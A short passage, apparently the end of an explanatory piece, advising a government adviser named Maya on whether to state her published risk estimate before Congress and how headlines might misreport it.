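| Says no number is needed | "Act now on AI, official tells Congress" | Might think the department supports a particular bill |

The headline about her number is the worst of the four, and resembles what happened to Christiano. But that headline could appear at any time, because the number is already on her blog. If her superiors agree, Maya should give the number herself and name the event before the percentage, so that a short clip is more likely to include both. An adviser who had never published an estimate would have a better case for declining. If the department won't let Maya give hers, she can decline and tell the senator where to find the blog post, which gives the event and date alongside the number.
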